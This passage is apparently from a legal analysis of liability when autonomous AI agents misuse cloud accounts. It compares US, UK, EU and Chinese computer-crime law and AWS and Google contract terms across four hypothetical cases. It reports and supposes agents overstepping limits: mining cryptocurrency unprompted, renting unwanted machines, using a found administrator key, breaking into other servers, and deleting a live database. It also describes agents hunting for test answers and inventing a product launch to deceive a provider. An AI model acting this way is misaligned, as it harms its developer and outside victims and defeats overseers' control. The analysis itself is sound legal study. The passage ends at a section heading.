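If no person told the agent to mine or to rent machines, these charges have no suitable defendant in cases A and B. Each offence requires a wrongdoer with a guilty mind and a separate victim, and the account holder is the only candidate for both. The account holder can't convert computer time it has paid for, can hardly defraud itself, and is free to slow down its own training system.

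California's law comes closest to covering the developer, since a company that starts an agent could be said to "cause" computer services to be used. But the company must do so knowingly and without permission. In cases A and B, nobody knew about the use, and the missing permission was the developer's own. The provider had already agreed to supply the machines, although its contract may forbid mining.

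The human cases also included evidence that made intent easy to infer. Armbrust moved his coins to an exchange and then moved the proceeds to his bank account, Thompson mined into her own wallet and deleted the traces from her victims' logs, and Parks bought a Mercedes. Such evidence may be missing in an agent's case, because the agent may send coins to a wallet that no person at the developer knows about.

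The developer would have had little financial reason to mine anyway, since people generally mine on rented machines only when someone else is paying. Victims lost roughly three and a half times the value of what Parks mined, six times what Armbrust mined and eight times what Khoo mined. If those ratios applied to case A, $6,200 of lost computing would yield about $760 to $1,800 in coins. The true figure depends on the coin and the processors.

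### When the cloud provider is the victim

The position changes if the developer in case B can't pay the $124,000, because the cloud provider then loses money. It has supplied 40 machines for a weekend and received nothing. But failing to pay a debt is not in itself fraud, and nobody at the developer was trying to deceive anyone when the agent ordered the machines. The provider can sue for its money like any other creditor.

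People at the developer can turn the unpaid bill into fraud if they lie to delay or avoid paying it, and the crime is then their lie rather than the agent's order. Parks left his bills unpaid, but he also tricked the providers into giving him more computing and letting him pay later, and deflected their questions about his usage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024). A manager who discovered the 40 machines, kept them running and invented a product launch to get more time to pay would be doing something similar. So would a manager who blamed an outside hacker to get the bill cancelled, knowing that the company's own agent had placed the orders.

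Cloud providers often give new customers free credit. An agent that spends its developer's credit on mining cryptocurrency has mostly wasted something the developer was entitled to use. But if the agent opened a series of accounts under invented names to collect more credit, it would be deceiving the provider into giving away computing, and the provider would be a victim.

There would still be no guilty person if the agent had thought of this by itself. A prosecutor would need to find someone who asked for the accounts, or who learned about them and kept using the credit. Wire fraud would be the more useful charge for small amounts, since it has no equivalent of the CFAA's $5,000 exception.

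### If an employee set the agent up to mine

Suppose one of the developer's engineers tells the agent to mine cryptocurrency on the developer's machines and send the coins to the engineer's own wallet. The agent does exactly what it does in case A, but here a person intended it, and the developer is a separate victim. The agent is the engineer's tool. The developer would not normally share the guilt, because the engineer wasn't mining for its benefit.

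The engineer's own permission to use the machines would still make an unauthorized access charge difficult. The damage offence would be possible if the mining slowed the training and the engineer intended it to. In California, § 502(c)(3) would fit better. If the engineer instead rented 40 machines, as in case B, and told the employer they were for testing, wire fraud would also be plausible.

A vaguer instruction would make the case against the engineer harder to prove. An engineer who told the agent to earn back some of its running costs, without mentioning mining, might not have known how it would use the processors. The California offence requires that knowledge, and intent to defraud would be even harder to prove.

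An engineer who had planted the instruction would have a strong motive to say that the agent came up with the idea. The cloud account's logs record the credential and the command, so they might look the same either way. Investigators would have to check the prompts, any files the agent read and, above all, who controls the wallet.

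## Do other countries draw the line differently?

In the United Kingdom, an employee can commit a computer crime by opening records that the employer has put off limits, even if the employee's password still works. The US Supreme Court left that question undecided in *Van Buren*. Chinese prosecutors also treat going beyond an owner's permission as intrusion. These differences matter less when an AI agent acts unprompted than when a person acts, because British, European and Chinese law all require a human who knew about the act, intended it or at least accepted it.

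### Whose consent counts in the United Kingdom?

Section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function in order to secure access to a program or data, if the person knows at the time that the access is unauthorized. The maximum sentence is two years. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the person obtained information or got past a barrier. Under section 17, running a program counts as access to it, so mining fits the British offence more easily than the American one.

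Section 17 also defines access as "unauthorised" if the person isn't entitled to control that kind of access to the program or data and has no consent from "any person who is so entitled". The account holder is normally the person entitled to control access to records in a cloud account, even if someone else owns the hardware.

This largely answers whether a company can break into its own account. In case C, where the agent opens customer records with an administrator's key it found, the developer controls access to those records. If the law treats the agent's act as the developer's own, the access is authorized. An individual engineer is a separate person from the developer and may well lack its consent, but commits the offence only if they know they lack it and intend the access.

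### From *Bignell* to *Allison*

The British courts decided a case similar to *Van Buren* more than twenty years earlier. In *DPP v Bignell*, two police officers asked a computer operator to look up cars in the Police National Computer for private reasons. The High Court held that they had not committed the section 1 offence, because they were entitled to have the database searched for police work.

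The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected that reasoning in 1999 in *R v Bow Street Magistrates, ex parte Allison*. A credit analyst at American Express in Florida used her access to open customer accounts that nobody had told her to work on, and passed the details to people who forged credit cards. The United States wanted Allison extradited for conspiring with her, so the Lords had to decide whether her access was unauthorized under British law.

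The House of Lords held that the access was unauthorized. Permission to open some accounts did not extend to others of the same kind, because the authority had to cover the actual data accessed, according to SCL's law report, *RE Allison; v Bow Street Magistrates’ Court, Ex Parte Allison* (1999). The Lords still thought the result in *Bignell* could be right, because the officers had only made a request and the operator who carried it out had stayed within his authority.

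The analyst's instructions barred her from the other accounts, but her computer system did not block her. Footnote 8 of *Van Buren* left open whether that kind of limit can make access unauthorized. Suppose a developer tells a human contractor never to open the customer records but gives the contractor a role that covers them. A contractor who knowingly opens them commits an offence under *Allison*, but probably doesn't under *Durenleau*, the Third Circuit's decision about shared passwords.

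A carelessly granted role is therefore a weaker defense in Britain than in the United States, but the employer must have made the limits clear. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which handles most prosecutions in England and Wales, tells prosecutors in its guidance *Computer Misuse Act* to check the employment contract, spoken advice and office practice. A contractor whose instructions never mentioned mining could argue that nobody had set that limit.

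### What would the owner have said?

A case about unwanted email suggests that some limits don't need to be written down. David Lennon was 16 when the company Domestic & General dismissed him. He set a program to "mail until stopped", and it sent the company about five million emails. A judge threw out the charge because the company's servers were set up to receive email. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006), two judges in the High Court disagreed with that ruling.

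Mr Justice Jack accepted that the owner of such a server normally consents to receiving email, much as a householder consents to receiving letters. But a householder doesn't consent to having the letter box "choked with rubbish". He suggested imagining that Lennon had asked the company for permission first. It would have wondered why he bothered to ask about sending one email about his dismissal, but it would have refused to let him send the whole flood.

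This test is very close to intended scope. A developer would be puzzled if its agent asked to install an ordinary software library, and would say no if it asked to mine cryptocurrency. A person who knowingly did what the agent does in case A would therefore struggle to claim consent.

Case B, where the agent rents 40 machines that nobody wanted, is harder because the developer would refuse but the cloud provider would supply them. Section 17(8), which applies to acts rather than access, requires consent from only one person who is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide, so the provider's consent might be enough.

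Lennon's lawyer also argued that nobody could say at which email the company's consent ended. The court replied that it should look at the conduct as a whole, and that Lennon had meant from the beginning to disrupt the system. A court could reason the same way about an agent that sets out to rent 40 machines. But if an agent adds one machine, finds it slow and adds another, it has no such plan at the start, so it is still hard to say when consent ended.

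*Lennon* is only a rough guide to cases involving agents. It concerned an outsider relying on implied consent, whereas a developer expressly gives its agent a role. The court also decided only that Lennon had a case to answer, under an older version of section 3. Parliament has since rewritten the section, but the textbook chapter *Computer misuse offences* (Ormerod and Laird, 2021) points out that the new wording does not settle disputes about consent.

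### Can running an unreliable agent be a crime?

The current section 3 looks more promising for a prosecutor. It covers a person who does an unauthorized act in relation to a computer, knows it is unauthorized, and either intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about doing so. The maximum sentence is ten years. Causing an act counts as doing it. The impairment can be temporary, and the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that any impairment happened.

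A developer might keep running an agent that it knows sometimes breaks out of its tests. If the agent then enters another company's server and disrupts it, as could happen in case D, the developer may have caused the commands to be sent, even though it didn't send them itself. English courts have sometimes read "cause" broadly. In *Environment Agency v Empress Car* (1998), an unknown person opened the tap on a company's diesel tank, and the House of Lords held that the company had caused the resulting river pollution. The Lords later warned against applying that decision outside pollution law, but it shows that an unexpected event doesn't always relieve a company of responsibility.

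Recklessness would probably not be hard to prove either. Ormerod and Laird write that recklessness is subjective here, meaning that the person must have been aware of the risk. A developer that had read reports of earlier breakouts would have been aware of it.

The charge is most likely to fail on knowledge, because someone must know that the act is unauthorized. Recklessness is enough only for the impairment. Ormerod and Laird think that deliberately avoiding the truth should count as knowledge, but that someone's passing thought that they might be exceeding their authority should not. An engineer who starts an agent is doing something the company allows. The agent's later entry into somebody else's server is unauthorized, but perhaps nobody at the company knows about it at the time.

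A prosecutor could try to overcome this by pointing out that an "act" includes a series of acts. At the 21% rate in the UK AI Security Institute's test, a company that started 50 independent runs would be practically certain that at least one would include something unauthorized. English law gives such certainty some weight, since in *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case, the House of Lords held that a jury may find intent where the defendant knew that death or serious injury was virtually certain.

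The argument is still a stretch, because knowing that something unauthorized will happen somewhere in 50 runs is different from knowing, during the twentieth run, that the agent is in someone else's server. It would be most persuasive against a company that had already seen several break-ins and carried on without changing anything.

Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) takes a similar view of section 1. The law firm thinks the intent to secure unauthorized access appears to be missing in the Hugging Face case. It sees a potential gap in the law where a company negligently or recklessly releases a system that can do this kind of harm.

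Another British offence fills a small part of that gap. Section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to deliberately or recklessly obtain personal data without the consent of the data controller, the organization that decides how the data is used. Here recklessness applies to obtaining the data, so a prosecutor wouldn't need to prove that anyone knew of the intrusion. A developer whose agent took another company's customer records might be liable, although the penalty is only a fine. In case C the developer is probably the controller, so the offence has the same problem of self-consent as section 1.

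### When is a British company guilty?

The UK recently made it much easier to convict companies. Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, a company is guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits within the scope of the manager's authority. Dechert's *The UK Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the section came into force on June 29, 2026, and applies to computer misuse.

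According to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), a company may be liable for a manager's crime even if the company is the victim, and good compliance procedures are no defence. If the head of a training team told an agent to mine cryptocurrency for the manager's own wallet, the developer would normally escape liability under US federal law, because the manager wasn't acting for its benefit. In Britain, the developer could lose its training time and also be guilty, provided the mining fell within the manager's authority.

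Section 250 doesn't apply when no senior manager has committed an offence. Whether someone is a senior manager depends on their real influence over decisions rather than their job title, and an agent might have a good deal of influence. But an agent can't commit an offence, so there is nothing to attribute to the company.

British courts also require a link to the country, such as a defendant or a target there. Among the known incidents, the AI Security Institute's test is the most obvious candidate for meeting this requirement, since the institute is British. A prosecutor would still have to find a person who knew during the test that the model was doing something unauthorized.

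### The 2026 reform plans

The UK government announced changes to the Computer Misuse Act in May 2026, but they concern security researchers. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes a planned defence for accredited researchers who scan systems connected to the internet. Only about 300 people hold the necessary accreditation. They would have to stop as soon as they found a weakness, and do the testing personally. The plans do not address whether a researcher who uses an AI agent is testing "personally".

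In February, Members of Parliament proposed adding two reviews of the Act to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but withdrew the proposals after ministers gave assurances, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*. In October, the government proposed an amendment to the same bill to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The bill was still before Parliament in mid-November. None of these proposals would create the offence of careless release that Mishcon de Reya discusses.

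### The European Union and the Budapest Convention

Directive 2013/40/EU sets minimum rules on computer crime, which EU countries write into their own criminal law. It defines "without right" as conduct "not authorised by the owner or by another right holder" of the system or part of it, or not permitted by national law. A developer that rents a machine is plausibly a right holder, so its permission should count for what happens inside its account.

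The definition is broad, but the access offence is narrower. EU countries must punish intentional access without right only where the person infringes a security measure, and they need not punish minor cases. Under the directive's introductory recitals, a breach of terms of service, or a dispute about private use of an employer's system, should not be the sole basis for a prosecution. This is close to the result in *Van Buren*. The minimum offence would probably not cover a person who mined on machines they were allowed to use, as in case A, or a person who rented machines with a valid role.

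Article 10 of the directive also requires that a company be answerable where poor supervision or control by one of its leaders allowed "a person under its authority" to commit an offence for the company's benefit. This applies even if neither the leader nor the company knew about the offence. At first, the rule seems to fit an AI developer that ignores its monitoring alerts.

Article 12 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, contains nearly the same rule. The United States, the UK and most EU countries have joined the treaty, but China hasn't. The convention refers to a "natural person", meaning a human being, acting under the company's authority, while the directive refers only to a "person". The convention's explanatory report describes this person as an employee or agent acting within the scope of their authority, and "agent" here means a human representative.

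An AI agent doesn't satisfy either version. The directive's wider wording may cover another company, such as a contractor, but software is neither a human nor a company. There also has to be an offence, and the offences require intent. The benefit to the company is doubtful too, because the agents that entered Hugging Face were looking for test answers, and stolen answers would have made OpenAI's test results worthless.

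It is reasonable to argue for amending the directive to cover risks from programs as well as employees, because the rule arguably exists to make companies control the risks they create. That argument is less persuasive as a reading of the current text, because courts generally don't stretch criminal laws beyond their wording. The rule could still apply if an engineer noticed that an agent had entered a competitor's server and let it continue for the company's benefit. The engineer might then have committed an offence, and the company could be liable for poor supervision.

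National law in Europe may go further because of how it defines intent. Dutch courts, for example, treat a person as acting intentionally if they knowingly accept a considerable chance of the result. A 21% chance that an agent will go outside its exercise could plausibly count as considerable, but the 0.004% in Anthropic's July review could not. Dutch law can also attribute conduct directly to a company that had power over the conduct and accepted it, and failing to take reasonable care to prevent it can count as acceptance. It is uncertain whether a program's conduct can be attributed this way, but a developer that knowingly runs an unreliable agent faces more legal risk under this approach than under the American or British one.

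### Chinese law, and why consent may not be enough

The ROME team worked for Alibaba, so Chinese law is the most natural one to apply to its mining agent. Article 285 of China's Criminal Law covers intruding into computer systems to obtain data and "illegal control" of a system. Illegal control suits mining well because it doesn't depend on taking any information. Article 286 covers deleting or altering data and interfering with a system so that it stops working normally.

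Which of the two offences applies depends on the damage. In a guiding case from 2020, the Supreme People's Court held that people who take control of servers without seriously damaging their functions commit the offence in Article 285, not Article 286. Mining that only slows down training would therefore normally count as illegal control under Article 285. Deleting a live database, as Replit's agent did, fits Article 286 better.

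Chinese authorities have applied these rules to insiders. In 2017 China's highest prosecution office published a guiding case about Gong Xu, an employee who had lent his login to an outsider so that the outsider could download company data to sell. According to the guidance, intrusion includes entering a system beyond the scope of the owner's authorization. A case much closer to ROME involved a Baidu maintenance engineer. According to Chinese press reports, a Beijing court sentenced him to three years in prison for mining on 155 of the company's servers, even though his job gave him access to them.

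The offence in Article 285 normally requires "serious circumstances", and under a 2011 judicial interpretation, a loss of 10,000 yuan is enough. The $6,200 of training time lost in case A is roughly 43,000 yuan (at about seven yuan to the dollar), so a person who caused that loss would be well over the threshold.

Intent has a broader meaning in China than in the American access offence. Under Article 14 of the Criminal Law, a person acts intentionally if they know their conduct will cause a harmful result and either want it or allow it to happen. A manager who knew an agent was inside another company's server and let it continue could meet that test. The ROME engineers couldn't have allowed mining they didn't yet know about. Companies can commit both offences, but a company's intent has to come from its people.

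If the engineers had discovered the mining and let it continue, the agent would no longer have been controlling the machines against their wishes, but allowing the mining would have created a different legal problem. Since September 2021, the Chinese government has banned new cryptocurrency mining projects and ordered existing ones to close. The same policy prohibits mining under the guise of running a data center. These restrictions apply whether or not the owner of the machines agrees to the mining.

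The restrictions don't make mining a crime in itself, and officials wrote them for mining businesses. It is unclear whether they cover a few hours of mining that nobody ordered. Still, they may help explain why the ROME team mentioned legal exposure even though the agent had mainly wasted Alibaba's own computing.

China also amended its Cybersecurity Law, effective January 1, 2026. A new article commits the state to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and security supervision for AI, but it doesn't specify who is responsible for an agent's conduct. The law's older duties may be more useful here, because regulators can penalize a company for neglecting them without proving that anyone intended an intrusion. Companies that operate networks must take technical measures against intrusions, monitor their networks and keep logs for at least six months.

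### The four cases compared

The first four rows below assume an employee deliberately does what the agent does, because that is where the laws differ most. The last row covers an agent that acts without anyone's knowledge. "Settled" means a statute or leading decision resolves the point fairly directly, and "inference" means the answer requires applying general rules to new facts.

| Case | United States | United Kingdom | European Union (minimum rules) | China |
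|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mining on allotted machines | Access is authorized (settled), but a damage charge is possible (inference) | Probably a section 3 offence if it slows the training (inference) | Probably no access offence, since no security measure is infringed (inference) | Probably illegal control, as in the Baidu case (inference) |
| B: renting 40 extra machines | Access is authorized (inference) | Unclear, because the provider consents and nothing is impaired (inference) | Probably no access offence (inference) | Possibly illegal control (inference) |
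| C: using a found administrator key | Probably exceeds authorized access (inference) | Section 1 offence if the employee knows the records are off limits (settled) | Probably an offence, if using the key infringes a security measure (inference) | Probably intrusion, if the circumstances are serious (inference) |
| D: entering another company's server | Offence (settled) | Offence (settled) | Offence, except in minor cases (settled) | Offence, if the circumstances are serious (settled) |
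| Any of these, if nobody knew or accepted the risk | No access offence (settled) | No offence under section 1 or 3 (settled) | No offence required (settled) | No offence under Article 285 or 286 (settled) |

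## What do cloud contracts say about an agent's conduct?

When an agent does harm without anyone's knowledge, usually nobody can be convicted under computer crime laws. Under a cloud contract, however, the account holder agrees in advance to take responsibility for whatever happens in its account. If its agent mines cryptocurrency or attacks another company, the provider can treat that as a breach of contract without showing that anyone intended it. But the provider decides whether to act on the breach, and the contract offers very little remedy to an account holder whose own agent has cost it money.

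### The AWS and Google terms

A cloud contract usually consists of several documents. The main one at Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the *AWS Customer Agreement* (AWS, 2026), last updated on June 1. The *AWS Service Terms* (AWS, 2026), updated on May 11, add rules for particular services and take priority if the two conflict. The current *AWS Acceptable Use Policy* (AWS, 2021) lists forbidden uses and took effect years before agents could run a cloud account by themselves.

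The *Google Cloud Terms of Service* cover mostly the same topics. The details below come from a version in force in 2025, unless a later date is given. Google's change log shows that it has changed the terms several times since then, largely to bring its office software under the same contract. The current *Google Cloud Acceptable Use Policy* replaced one dated February 9, 2026.

| Question | AWS | Google Cloud |
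|---|---|---|
| Who answers for activity in the account? | The customer, whether or not it authorized the activity | The customer, for "any use" of the account |
| May customers mine cryptocurrency? | No | Only with Google's prior written approval |
| May they attack networks? | No, whoever owns the network | No. One rule protects Google's own services, and general bans on unlawful or invasive use cover other targets |
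| When can the provider suspend service? | Immediately on notice, for a security risk, a material breach or an unpaid bill | Immediately for mining or to protect its services, and after 24 hours if the customer doesn't correct a policy violation |
| When can it end the contract? | On 30 days' notice for any reason, or immediately for some problems that the customer can't fix | On 30 days' notice for any reason, or after a material breach that the customer doesn't fix within 30 days |
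| Who pays if an outsider sues the provider? | The customer, if the claim concerns any activity in its account | The customer, if the claim arises from its applications, its data or a forbidden use |
| How much can one side owe the other in damages? | Up to 12 months' fees for the services involved, not counting bills and indemnity | Up to 12 months' fees, with similar exceptions |
| Do any terms name AI agents? | Yes, for payments that agents make | Yes, in the rules on forbidden uses and indemnity |

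These are standard terms, and large customers often negotiate their own. Google's published terms don't apply to a customer that has signed a separate version, and companies that rent thousands of processors to train AI models may well have signed one. ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency on its developer's training machines, ran on Alibaba Cloud, so neither contract covered it.

### Why the provider doesn't have to prove intent

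Under their agreement with AWS, customers are "responsible for all activities that occur under your account", whether or not they authorized the activity and whether an employee, a contractor or a stranger carried it out. The only exception is activity that results from AWS's breach of the agreement.

AWS did not write this rule for AI agents, since the same wording appears in an older AWS agreement, apparently from 2017, that a company filed with US securities regulators. One obvious use of the rule is to decide who is responsible when someone uses a stolen password. When Paige Thompson used stolen credentials to mine cryptocurrency on servers in other people's AWS accounts, a rule like this would have made her victims responsible to AWS for what she ran there. It is much easier to hold a developer responsible under the rule when an agent uses the developer's own credential.

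The agreement lists "agents" with contractors as examples of third parties who might act under an account, so the word almost certainly means human or corporate representatives. This makes little difference to an AI agent's developer, because the rule covers all activities regardless of who or what carries them out.

A developer's lawyer might still point out that being responsible for something is different from having done it. Under AWS's mining rule, "you" will not use its services to mine, and the developer could argue that it must pay for its agent's mining but did not mine. The agreement goes further in one place, where it treats customers as having taken any action they permit or help a "person or entity" to take, but software is neither.

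I doubt this argument would succeed. The customer also promises to "ensure" that its use of the services will not violate AWS's policies, which include the mining ban. Under US law, someone who promises a result generally breaches the contract if it doesn't happen, however careful they were. For example, a builder who promises to finish a house by June breaches the contract by finishing in July, even if a subcontractor caused the delay.

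Google's terms make the customer responsible for "any use of its Account", without mentioning whether the customer authorized that use. They also require the customer to make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent and stop unauthorized use. A developer with sensible spending limits and monitoring could meet that requirement even if its agent misbehaved, but it would still be responsible for the misbehavior.

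Some of the rules do depend on intent. Both providers forbid using their services in a way "intended" to avoid fees or get around quotas, and Google gives the example of opening several accounts that work as one. If an agent opens extra accounts because its first one has reached a quota, the provider has to decide whose intention that was. The contracts don't explain how, so the same difficulty arises as in criminal law.

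AWS could often rely on a different rule, which requires customers to make sure the information they give AWS is accurate, including in requests for higher usage limits. If an agent invents a product launch to get a higher limit, its developer has broken this rule whether or not anyone meant to deceive AWS.

The developer may also be responsible for agents that its customers run. If it rents machines from AWS and lets customers run agents on them, those customers are "End Users" under the agreement, and the developer is responsible for their use of the service. If it learns that one of them has caused a breach of the agreement, it must cut off that customer's access immediately.

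### Terms that mention AI agents

Google's acceptable-use policy expressly applies to customers' use of "AI Agents". According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, Google added agents to the restrictions in its main terms on October 12, 2026. Customers may not use agents to mine cryptocurrency without Google's approval or to avoid fees. Their duty to cover Google's losses from third-party claims now includes breaches involving agents.

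Google defines "AI Agent" in its separate terms for particular services. A developer might argue that an agent it built falls outside that definition, but that argument wouldn't help the developer in case A. Mining on a rented Google machine is a use of Google's services whatever software does it, and the older rule already required approval. The new wording probably matters more when a customer uses an agent supplied by Google to do something on another company's website, where it is less obvious that the customer is misusing Google's cloud.

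The AWS terms that deal most directly with agents concern payments. AWS's AgentCore Payments service lets developers build agents that pay outside sellers from digital wallets. According to ConductAtlas (2026), developers who use it accept full liability for transactions and disputes, and AWS takes no responsibility for the companies that provide the wallets. An agent's payments can therefore leave the developer with losses that don't appear on the cloud bill.

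### The four cases under AWS's terms

In case A, the agent mines on the eight machines its developer already rents. AWS's ban has no exception for small amounts or for mining that nobody ordered, so the developer is probably in breach as soon as the mining starts. AWS can tell the developer to remove the mining software. If the problem isn't fixed within two business days, AWS can disable the software or, if necessary, suspend the service. It can also suspend the account immediately on notice if it reasonably considers the breach material (serious enough to matter to the contract as a whole) or thinks the mining could harm its systems.

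AWS would struggle to win damages in case A because the developer paid full price for the machines, so AWS has lost very little. If an engineer finds the mining software and deletes it before AWS notices, the breach may have no consequences. The developer has lost $6,200 worth of training time, but the contract gives it no way to recover that from anyone.

In case B, the agent rents 40 more machines for a weekend. This costs the developer much more than the mining, but it isn't a breach. Renting machines is what the service is for, and AWS has no rule against renting more than one needs. The developer simply owes $124,000, and the contract doesn't let it deduct anything it thinks AWS owes in return. AWS can charge interest of 1.5% a month on late payments:

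$124,000 × 0.015 = $1,860 a month

If the developer doesn't pay, it is in breach, and AWS can suspend the whole account, including the eight machines that are still training. Google's terms are similar. Fees are non-cancellable unless the law requires otherwise. Google refunds billing errors only as credit, and a correct bill for machines that nobody wanted doesn't count as a billing error.

If the agent instead used the 40 machines for mining, the developer would owe the bill and also be in breach of contract.

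Case C, where the agent opens customer records with an administrator's key it found, barely concerns AWS. The records are the developer's own content. AWS makes customers responsible for configuring their accounts securely, so leaving the key in a file the agent can read is the developer's mistake. AWS's acceptable-use policy forbids violating the security of "any" computer system, which taken literally could include the developer's own storage area, but AWS has no obvious reason to punish the developer when the agent opens the developer's own records.

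AWS might be more concerned if opening the records broke a privacy law, because customers also promise to use the service lawfully. If the people in the records sued AWS, the developer would have to cover AWS's losses from the claim, but this obligation would not benefit those people.

The clearest breach is in case D, where the agent enters another company's server. AWS's ban on violating the security of any network or computer applies even if nobody committed a crime, so AWS doesn't need to rely on its separate rule against illegal activity.

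AWS can suspend the developer immediately on notice because the agent poses a security risk to a third party. It can also end the contract at once if the problem "is not capable of being remedied". A completed break-in arguably fits that description, but stopping the agent could also count as a remedy. The interpretation matters because AWS normally keeps a departing customer's data for 30 days, but doesn't promise to if it ends the contract for this kind of reason.

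The developer must also indemnify AWS, which means covering its losses and legal costs if the other company sues AWS over the attack. The indemnity applies to any activity in the account, so AWS doesn't have to show that the developer was careless. If a court orders AWS to hand over records for such a claim, the developer must also pay for the time AWS's employees spend responding.

The limit on damages doesn't help much here. For ordinary claims under the contract, neither side owes more than the customer paid for the relevant services in the previous 12 months. If the developer had rented its eight machines for a full year, the limit would be

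8 machines × $50 × 8,760 hours = $3,504,000

But the limit doesn't apply to the bill or the indemnity. If the other company won $10 million from AWS because of the attack, the developer would owe AWS the full amount. Such a claim might well fail, because AWS only rented out the machines, but the developer would still have to pay for AWS's defense.

AWS's terms differ slightly for customers in the European Union. These customers don't have to indemnify AWS for losses it caused through gross negligence or willful misconduct, and their limit on damages doesn't protect either side from liability for its own gross negligence. A European developer that kept running an agent after several break-ins could therefore lose that protection. This is one of the few places in the contract where it matters how careful the developer was.

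### The provider can enforce its terms but doesn't have to

AWS's agreement lets it suspend a customer, and its acceptable-use policy says it "may investigate" suspected violations, but neither document requires it to act. If AWS ignores a customer's mining for months, it can still enforce the ban later, because under the agreement, failing to enforce a rule doesn't waive it. Google's terms contain a similar provision, so a developer can't safely treat a provider's silence as permission.

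In case A, the provider has little financial reason to look for the mining, since it earns its usual fee anyway. It has much more reason to act in case D, where the victim may complain and other customers may suffer if people block traffic from the provider's network.

AWS also promises not to access customers' content except as necessary to provide its services or comply with the law, so it would often have to detect mining from outside the customer's machines, for example from their network traffic. Google reserves the right to review customers' applications and data when it investigates a possible violation of its acceptable-use policy, but it doesn't promise to do so.

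If AWS investigates, it may consider the customer's "ability and willingness to comply", including its procedures for preventing violations. A developer that logs its agents' commands and shuts down a misbehaving agent within minutes would have a better case for leniency than one that learned of an attack from its victim. This gives the developer a practical reason to monitor its agents but doesn't guarantee a lighter response.

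Google could suspend a customer immediately for almost any violation of its acceptable-use policy, even though a 24-hour period applies to such violations. The 2025 terms also allow immediate suspension for breaching a separate list of restrictions, which includes a ban on violating the acceptable-use policy.

### Suspension can hurt the developer more than the agent did

Suppose the developer in case A also runs a product for paying customers in the same AWS account. AWS may suspend "any portion or all" of the services. If it suspends everything over $6,200 of wasted training time, the developer's whole business could go offline. AWS can keep billing for services during the suspension, and it excludes liability for lost profits and for the service being unavailable.

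A provider would often choose something milder, such as disabling one machine, because it wants to keep a paying customer. But the developer can't insist on this. Google promises to lift an immediate suspension once the developer has resolved the cause, while AWS's agreement has no equivalent promise.

One clear advantage of suspension over the legal rules discussed so far is speed. In case D, AWS could cut off the agent during the attack without going to court or finding out what anyone at the developer intended. A provider that reads abuse reports promptly may therefore help the company under attack more than a criminal statute would.

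### Who can rely on the terms?

The contracts mainly protect the provider and, through rules against interference, its other customers. They don't give the developer a claim against its own agent, which isn't a party to the contract and has no money. The developer also can't use the mining ban to make AWS pay for failing to stop the agent, because AWS supplies its services "as is" and disclaims responsibility for unauthorized access to the account.

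In 2023, Google said it would reimburse customers of its premium security service for up to $1 million in costs from unauthorized cryptocurrency mining, as Weiss (2023) reported in *Fortune*. The offer fits a case where a thief breaks into an account much better than one where an agent mines with a credential its developer gave it. To claim the money, the developer would have to argue that its own software's use of the account was "unauthorized".

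Both providers' terms rule out rights for third parties, with a few exceptions such as AWS's affiliates, which can benefit from the indemnity. The company that owns the server in case D can report the attack to AWS, but it can't sue the developer for breaking AWS's policy or require AWS to suspend the developer. The same is true of the customers whose records the agent opens in case C. They may have claims under other laws, but not under the developer's contract with its cloud provider.

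Breaking these terms doesn't by itself make an agent's access unauthorized under the CFAA, but continuing to use the service after the provider withdraws permission might.

We may not learn for a long time how well the account rules work for AI agents, because most disputes between AWS and its US customers go to binding arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge. An arbitrator could rule on whether a developer "used" AWS to mine cryptocurrency when only its agent did, and other developers might never hear about it. Under Google's standard US terms, disputes go to courts in Santa Clara County, California, so a public ruling is more likely to come from a case involving a Google customer.

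## What does shared responsibility assign, and what does it leave out?

Cloud providers use shared responsibility models to divide security tasks between themselves and their customers. When an AI agent misuses its developer's account, almost every task that failed is the customer's. The models don't cover who pays for the result, and none of them addresses customers whose own software works against them.

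### How providers divide the work

In AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS handles security "of" the cloud and the customer handles security "in" the cloud. On an ordinary rented machine, AWS looks after the building, the hardware and the virtualization layer, which is the software that splits one physical computer among several customers. The customer looks after the operating system, the programs it installs and the firewall settings. The customer is responsible for less when AWS runs more of the service. For a storage service such as Amazon S3, AWS also runs the operating system, and the customer manages its data, encryption options and permissions.

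Google Cloud divides responsibility in much the same way. With finished applications such as its office software, Google does most of the security work, but customers still control who has access and what data they store. Under Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud*, customers are responsible for their data, accounts, access management and endpoints (the devices that connect to the service), whichever type of service they rent.

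All three providers make the customer responsible for access rules, and that responsibility covers most of what goes wrong in the four cases. In case A, the agent installs mining software on machines whose programs the developer manages. In case B, the developer wrote the role that let the agent rent 40 extra machines. In case C, someone at the developer left an administrator's key in a file the agent could read.

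Case D fits the shared responsibility models less well. The developer controls what leaves its machines, so it could have blocked the agent's attack on another company's server. But the models are about protecting the customer's own systems, and AWS doesn't list protecting outsiders from a customer as a task. For that protection, the other company has to rely on AWS to enforce its acceptable-use policy.

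### Is the model part of the contract?

AWS publishes the shared responsibility model as guidance on its website, without mentioning liability or bills. Older versions of the AWS Customer Agreement excluded "whitepapers or other marketing materials" from the policies that bind customers, and the web page describing the model arguably falls in that category. This matters less in practice because the agreement separately makes customers responsible for configuring their accounts securely.

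The shared responsibility model and the contract can still assign responsibility differently. Suppose an agent breaks through the virtualization layer and reads another customer's files on the same physical computer. Under the model, AWS is responsible for maintaining that layer. But under the contract, the developer is responsible for all activity in its account unless AWS's breach of the agreement caused it. A flaw in the virtualization software isn't automatically a breach, so the developer could still be responsible for what the agent did.

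### The versions written for AI

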